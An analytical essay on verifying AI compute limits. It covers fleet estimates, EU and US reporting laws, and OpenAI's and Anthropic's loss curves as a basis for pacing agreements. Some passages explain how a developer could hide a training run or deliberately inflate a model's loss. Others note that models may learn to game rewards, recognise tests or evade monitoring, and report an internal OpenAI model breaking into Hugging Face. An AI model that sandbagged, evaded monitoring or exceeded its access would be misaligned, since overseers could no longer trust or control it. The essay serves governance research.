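| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
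| SpaceXAI (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These ranges are much narrower than a factor of 30. SpaceXAI's is the narrowest, since most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. Google DeepMind's is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

Epoch AI could check the power-based estimate for OpenAI against reported cloud spending. For the end of 2025, spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the estimates are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

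The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more seriously. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in the estimate, wrote for its own investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI could not tell whether this was because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips or used different accounting.

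Spending figures for 2026 are better because Anthropic had to publish accounts when it applied to list its shares. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But spending is a poor guide to how many chips a company uses, because prices vary with the length of the contract. According to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5.0 billion went on short-term compute that cost "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts.

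The filing's wording does not settle how much more. If all $10 billion had been spent on H100s at $2 an hour, it would have paid for about 2.3 million running throughout the quarter. If the half spent on short-term compute had cost $4 an hour instead, the total would have been about 1.7 million. Spending could also fall while the fleet grows. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online.

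### Final runs and the rest of research

Outsiders also can't tell much from a total about how a company divides its compute. The best-known estimate of that division covers OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, the company expected to spend $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would put the research compute bought in 2024 at $2 billion and the total for training and research at $5 billion.

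Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost roughly $500 million. That is a tenth of the $5 billion and about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending. The rest of the $5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The exact share of research spending that goes to final training runs is uncertain. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years, the share falls to about 8%. GPT-4.5's run alone could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices. Denain and Wu had no newer figure for OpenAI in March 2026, and their 22.6% for MiniMax drops to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models. Still, none of these changes would make final runs the larger part of research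 spending.

Later figures show only the broader split between research and inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. From press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference.

A chart showing only each model's final training run would have left out about 90% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The spending figures come from press reports of projections, and Epoch AI calls them quite uncertain. If they are roughly right, a rival relying on the chart could have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down when its research spending was rising. Such a chart is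 still useful for checking a limit on the size of released models' final runs, but on its own it would be close to useless for checking a cap on capabilities research.

### Could anyone notice a hidden run?

The invented run described earlier used 30,000 H100s for 93 days, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With 5% more training data, it would exceed 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company with one million H100s carries out this slightly longer run and does not report it. The run would occupy 3% of the company's H100s.

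No outside observer could detect that in the public totals. The 30,000 chips draw about 44 megawatts. OpenAI appears to round its power figures to the nearest 100 megawatts, so they can be off by up to 50 megawatts from rounding alone. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

Even for SpaceXAI, the low end of Epoch AI's range is 10% below the middle estimate. For OpenAI, the gap is nearly 500,000 chips, enough for 16 such runs at once. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A fleet growing at that pace adds 3% about every nine days.

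More accurate totals would not reveal the hidden run, because the run does not change them. The company already has the chips and pays for them, and only has to move 3% of them from one job to another. Satellite images might reveal a new building big enough for 30,000 chips, but not what those chips were doing.

The size of a company's fleet sets an upper limit on the compute it could have used for training. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy that whole fleet for more than nine months, so a good estimate of fleet size would be strong evidence about compliance with a ceiling that high. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs less than 1% of the fleet's annual capacity. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a fleet estimate could rule out a violation only for a company with fewer than about 8,000 H100s, and every developer in the table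 has far more.

A company that hid a training run might reveal it by releasing the model, since an unexpectedly strong model would make rivals suspicious. The company could reply that it had found better training methods, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. If it kept the model for its own researchers, outsiders would probably learn of the run only if someone inside the company disclosed it.

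## Reports that the law requires

A government can order a company to report its numbers and fine it for refusing, so it does not have to rely on satellite images and spending figures. The European Union does this for training compute. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover, but neither law requires developers to report it.

### The American order of 2023

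The first major rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. The order required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and how the model had performed in safety tests.

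The order also required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify which number format to use, or what to include in a model's total compute.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would cover a company's plans for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress has not replaced it. As of 4 November 2026, no federal law set general rules for private AI systems, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Reports on planned runs and whole clusters would have been more useful for verifying an agreement than most of what companies now have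 to file.

### What the European Union collects

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets that chapter. The chapter normally covers a model if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must keep technical documentation that includes the model's parameter count and the compute, time and energy used to train it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see this documentation. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model falls into the Act's top category.

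That top category is for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs in it once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

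Companies allocate chips to a big run long before it begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute before pretraining starts. The notification gives the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explains the method. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, but it should keep tracking the total during training and any later development of the model.

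Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the threshold and the two-week deadline, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one and tens of models would soon pass 10^25.

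The public sees little of this because the notifications and documentation are confidential. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list is only weak evidence about compute, since the Commission can add a model on other grounds, such as its test scores or number of business users.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore pay up to $600 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the Commission probably has to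 take most developers' reported compute on trust.

### What California and New York collect

California enacted *SB 53* in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models have extra duties if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

As enacted, SB 53 requires three kinds of disclosure:

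- **To the public.** Every developer of a frontier model publishes a transparency report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The report covers things like intended uses and supported languages. Large developers add a summary of their risk assessments, and they also publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk.
- **To the state, after an incident.** Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger.
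- **To the state, routinely.** Large developers send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

None of these has to state how much compute a model took. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version instead uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After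 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes two other changes. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. It also replaced New York's company-wide compute test for a "large" developer with California's revenue test.

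Large developers must register with the state by the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect, and the registration portal opened on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), all frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. The state attorney general has since set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

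The American fines are small compared with the cost of training. The hypothetical run would cost well over $100 million in chip rental, and a first fine would add less than 1% to that. A fine of that size would hardly deter a company that had decided to break an agreement with its rivals.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's guidelines explain in detail how to count compute. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The state laws cover counting in much less detail.

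| | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | more than 10^25 FLOP | more than 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | count | count |
| Generating synthetic data | counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | no stated rule |
| Training the teacher in distillation | does not count | no stated rule |
| Training models that the developer later merges | counts | no stated rule |
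| Abandoned runs and experiments | do not count if they contributed only lessons for people | no stated rule |
| Recomputation to save memory | does not count | no stated rule |
| Unit | a model, from its large pretraining run onwards | a model, with a revenue test for the company |
| Error allowed | 30% | none stated |
| Who receives the compute figure | the Commission | nobody |

Whether a model must be reported can depend as much on the laws' definitions as on their thresholds. The simplest case is a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's. The hypothetical model, at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP after pretraining, would have to be notified to the European Commission but would trigger no reporting duty in California.

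**Synthetic data.** If the invented run includes the synthetic data described earlier and the company keeps that text private, the total under the Commission's rule is 1.2 × 10^26. California's definition covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Generating training text in advance is not clearly any of these, so the company could report 9.6 × 10^25 for the same model and treat it as outside the law. If the company published the text, the European figure would also fall to 9.6 × 10^25, because the Commission leaves out public data.

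**Someone else's base model.** If a second company uses 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to modify the invented base model, California law may apply where European law does not. The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies another's model as responsible for a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's compute. That threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP here, so the second company would not have to notify the Commission. California adds the compute used for the modification to that of the original training, which gives 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. On a literal reading of California's law, the second company has trained a frontier model, even though it used less than a tenth of that compute.

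Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to reach a third of the original model's training compute, but the most intensive kinds can. Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 took nearly six times as much compute as training the base model, so under the Commission's rule Cursor would probably be responsible for a new model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed threshold instead. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis gives that threshold as 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

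**Distillation.** The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model but includes the forward passes that generate private synthetic data. It does not say which rule applies when the teacher makes predictions about existing text. For example, training a student with 50 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters would use another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to process the same text. Counting the teacher's predictions would bring the student's total to 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. They seem to count under the general rule, but a company could reasonably argue for leaving them out.

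New York's law as first signed also explicitly covered distilled models, which a developer makes by training on a larger model or its output, according to the National Law Review. New York then adopted California's definition, which has no such clause.

The Commission would let a company leave a failed first attempt out of its compute total, provided that nothing from it went into the finished model. California's law does not specify whether to count such attempts. But it defines a frontier developer to include a company that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so a company that abandoned such a run would still be covered.

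**Several products from one base.** In Europe, a model includes everything its developer does to it after the large pretraining run. Three products built from the hypothetical base model would therefore be one model, with the base counted once, though the guidelines do not cover this kind of branching. In California, each product would more naturally count as a separate model just above 10^26 operations, with its own transparency report.

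For merged models, the Commission counts the training of every component, not only the largest, as *Training Compute Thresholds* had suggested. An agreement between developers should copy the Commission's rule, because it stops a company from training a large model in pieces.

The allowance for error would be harder to copy. Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For a model reported at 9.6 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. That range is enough to show that the model is above 10^25, but it would not show whether the developer had complied with a ceiling of 10^26. The Act lets the Commission set measurement methods that make the documentation comparable and verifiable, and stricter methods would help both regulators and rivals.

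### Models that a company keeps for itself

A developer that uses its best model only to speed up its own research may not have to notify anyone in Europe. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used for research and development before that point. The guidelines do treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when the model is essential to a service for customers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

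California's law covers a frontier developer even if it has released nothing. But a model that stays inside the company gets no transparency report, and the state learns about it mainly through the confidential risk summaries, which cover danger rather than size. Neither system produces the two dates that a rival would need to check a promise to delay internal use of a new model.

### Whether compute picks out the right models

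Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed number is likely to miss the dangerous models. Small models regularly overtake much larger ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, within a year of its release. The formula for training compute and the published token counts give about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama, less than a fifth as much.

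Hooker also pointed out that training compute does not reflect some gains, such as those from better data, tools and longer thinking. She recommended combining other measures of risk with thresholds that are updated as the field changes, for example by selecting the top few per cent of each year's models.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo argued that laws had treated large pretraining runs as a bottleneck because few companies could afford one, so regulators knew whom to watch. If developers can get further by improving a base model after pretraining, or by letting it reason for longer, as reasoning models do, more companies can reach a given level of ability, and regulators can learn less from the size of a pretraining run about which companies to watch. Caputo wanted regulators to rely more on transparency and to look for other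 bottlenecks.

The rules in force partly address Caputo's concern, because both the EU and California count reinforcement learning. They don't count the compute a model uses when it answers, and they leave the compute used to train a teacher model out of its student's total. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would already put some of the most capable models in the world below the American threshold.

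Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only has to determine who must report. Heim and Koessler argued this in 2024, proposing that tests then be used to find out whether the selected models are dangerous. The Commission, which calls compute an "imperfect proxy", has adopted this approach. A developer can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not belong in the top category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

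I find the reply convincing for a threshold that is low and easy to correct, because getting no report on a dangerous model is worse than making the developer of a harmless one do some paperwork. The EU's threshold errs towards selecting too many models. The state laws have a higher threshold and no comparable way for an official to add a model that falls below it, so Hooker's objection is stronger against them. The reply doesn't support a ceiling on run size, because a ceiling limits compute itself and nobody looks more closely at a model that stays under it.

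### Whether a rival could use the reports

Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that European law already contains much of what Amodei asked for in his September essay. The law does not cap compute, however, or give developers access to each other's figures, so a developer would need the regulator's help to check a rival's promise against the required reports.

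The regulator could help developers verify each other's commitments without publishing anything. Suppose two developers promise not to train any model with more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a year. Both sell their models in Europe, so the AI Office should have a notification for every model above 10^25 FLOP that either intends to release there. If both developers agreed, the office could tell each one whether all of the other's reported figures were under the limit, without revealing the figures themselves.

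The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no procedure for such a confirmation, so the companies would have to waive confidentiality and the Commission would have to agree to give it. With a 30% allowance for error, the office could vouch only for models reported at less than about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, unless the companies promised greater precision. It would be confirming the developers' own estimates, many made before training began, and could confirm nothing about abandoned runs or models kept purely for research. Still, lying to the Commission could have far worse consequences for a company than lying to a competitor, so a notified figure is more credible than a private assurance.

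California and New York could not confirm even that much, because they don't collect the figure. They offer only an indirect signal. A developer that releases a model without the transparency report SB 53 requires is implicitly claiming that the model took no more than 10^26 operations, and it breaks the law if that is false. Rivals can see whether a report exists, but many developers publish similar documents for all their models, so the presence of a report doesn't show whether the model exceeded the threshold.

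## Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for each model

The European Commission keeps the compute figures it receives confidential, so a rival depends mostly on what a company chooses to publish. In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining loss, but not the training compute, for each of a long series of models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. More compute usually lowers the loss, but better training methods lower it too, and nobody can separate the two effects from the loss alone.

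### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist published first, on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so people also call it log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and checks what probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 90% would add 0.11 to the sum used to calculate the loss, 50% would add 0.69, and 10% would add 2.3.

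OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on a fixed set of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. In terms of perplexity, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5. These numbers are low because much of any program is easy to predict.

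Pachocki argues that loss is worth watching because developers don't design most of an AI model's abilities one by one. They train a very good predictor on a vast body of text and then harness what it has learned, so progress in training predictors is the best guide to future abilities. Loss on a fixed text also stays useful for longer than standard tests, which go out of date within months. In OpenAI's series, striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear at losses below 0.8, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

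Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. That range includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so a model with that loss would on average be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. He also expects that by then the main current ways of auditing a model's alignment will work less well, and models will realise more often that someone is testing them.

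*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the resulting proposal. By the time anyone first uses such models, developers would agree on how to evaluate them and how to look for holes in the argument that a model is safe. They would also adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross the first limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and developers would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

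He did not say that the first limit should be 0.70, and several OpenAI employees said soon after that the post was not a specific proposal. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later, also without giving a number.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to them. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit.

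The difference matters for a limit in Pachocki's range, because OpenAI would need about 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier pace but less than five months at the later one.

Amodei attributes the general speed-up in AI to AI helping to build the next generation of AI. If that also explains the bend in OpenAI's curve, the steep fall could continue or get steeper. But gw (2026), a LessWrong user, offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* and called it the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, when the curve bends, it had a new model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had been storing up, and then quickly scaled up several times with chips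 it already had. gw did not claim this was definitely right, but thought METR was wrong to leave it out.

The earlier part of the curve fits this account fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously over those years, but apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

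A rough average shows how much the result depends on that flat stretch. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. If OpenAI reached 0.76 around September 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice METR's slow rate and just over a quarter of its fast one. Someone who thinks the gains were delayed would use 0.043 as the underlying pace, while someone who thinks research has sped up would use 0.156.

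The steep part of the curve covers only about nine months, which is too short to show whether delayed gains or faster research caused the drop. Either would produce a flat line followed by a drop. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the decline should slow once it has used up its backlog of improvements, but a rival deciding whether to join an agreement may not want to wait a year to find out.

A compute figure beside each point would help. Suppose that a company's existing methods lower its loss by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in compute, and that two successive models score 0.88 and 0.78. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same fall in loss could have very different causes:

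| Compute for the second model, relative to the first | Fall due to scale | Fall due to better methods | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 0.10 | none | none |
| 10 times as much | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10-fold |
| The same | none | 0.10 | 100-fold |

OpenAI did not publish a table with this last column, or the compute figures needed to calculate it. Raschka welcomed the release but asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

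Compute figures would answer only part of gw's question. A tenfold gain in efficiency could come from ideas that people had in 2024 and OpenAI first used in 2026, or from ideas that AI agents produced in a few weeks. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know when the company discovered each improvement. The company could show this with dated records of its smaller experiments, but companies guard such records closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up its research.

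### What a given amount of compute buys

A company that has measured how the existing methods in the table affect loss can calculate its efficiency gains. Outsiders have to run their own experiments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han did this with public methods and data to find out how much pretraining had improved between 2019 and 2025, and why.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) selected, for each year, a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, a small collection of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models with different combinations, such as an old recipe and new text,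 using up to 10^19 FLOP.

They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by their loss on a fixed text. A model does better on text that resembles its training data, so part of any difference in loss would have come from that resemblance. The test scores were noisier than loss would have been, so they trained several copies of some models to reduce the noise.

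At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text made training 12.0 times as efficient, meaning that a model needed a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Better models made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, as adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If they are fully independent, the factors multiply to about 44, which means efficiency nearly doubled every year.

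Growth at that rate would quickly weaken a limit on run size. After three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve as much as a run nearly seven times as large would have when the agreement began.

The experiments were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP run, though, and the result may not hold at that scale. Patel and Han say that small models gain more from carefully chosen text because they have so little room to store what they learn. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which small-scale tests don't measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical design that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. So the 44 is not a good estimate for frontier models, where the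 balance between data and design could be quite different.

Still, training efficiency is certain to improve somewhat, which limits what a rival can learn by comparing another company's reported loss with its reported compute. Suppose the rival estimates from its own experience that reaching a loss of 0.78 takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the other company reports 10^26. The company might have hidden half of its run, or it might equally have made a year's ordinary progress in training methods. A tenfold gap would be harder to explain by such progress, so the comparison would be more useful for catching large misstatements than small ones.

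Efficiency growth is also the best argument for limiting loss rather than compute, because a loss limit would apply no matter how efficiently a company trained its base model. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus and speaking personally, who thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because compute efficiency gains seemed to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

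### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called OpenAI's release a valuable contribution, offered to work on shared measures, and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data.

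Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and a complete system would have to address them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, describes them.

**Loss leaves out reinforcement learning.** Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better:

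| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If a rule barred models with a loss below 0.90, OpenAI could have trained o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

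The index is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check it. But the pattern agrees with Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o and o1-high on science questions, and with an independent study of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with loss held fixed.

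If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover. Halving the pace would still be a substantial slowdown and, if it lasted several years, much more than the extra year or two that Amodei asked for.

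**Companies could manipulate the number.** A company can change the loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Under this kind of limit, it would want its base model to look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual incentive. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. A company could also raise the loss more subtly by making the model less confident in all its predictions. If the model gave the right token a probability of 80% instead of 90%, its loss on that token would double from 0.11 to 0.22, though its first choice would be the same.

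Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives. Kaplan's post suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from trying. An evaluator with access to the model could probably catch such crude tricks by checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Small choices in training would be harder to challenge, because the company could have had good reasons for them.

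**A limit could push companies towards more dangerous methods.** If developers could no longer improve their base models, they would put more compute into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained on rewards can learn to get a high score in ways that nobody intended. Lorica notes that companies could also spend the wait finding better ways to train. Zach Stein-Perlman similarly objected, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, that better methods would accumulate during the limit and a company could use them all at once when the agreement ended. He would rather cap compute or, failing that, delay the use of new models.

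Compute reports would be useful even if the companies agreed to a limit on loss. If each company reported its pretraining and reinforcement learning compute separately, its rivals could see whether it was moving chips from one to the other. The companies could then agree on a second limit for reinforcement learning compute, which a limit on loss cannot restrict.

Kaplan proposes using several measures together. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief adds that the post includes outside checks by evaluators embedded in the companies and by independent testers, which neither of OpenAI's essays mentions. Kaplan's main concern is recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and the speed-up in research is the most direct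 sign of it among these measures. It is also the hardest to quantify, and a company can't look it up in a log as it can with chip-hours.

Anthropic has been less open about compute than about loss. Secondary reports say it stated that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, that would be a rare statement from a leading developer about the size of its recent runs, but a rival could not rely on it to check a ceiling. "Most" allows exceptions, which could be the strongest models. The statement also doesn't cover models that Anthropic keeps for its own use, and the total for each model depends on how compute is counted.

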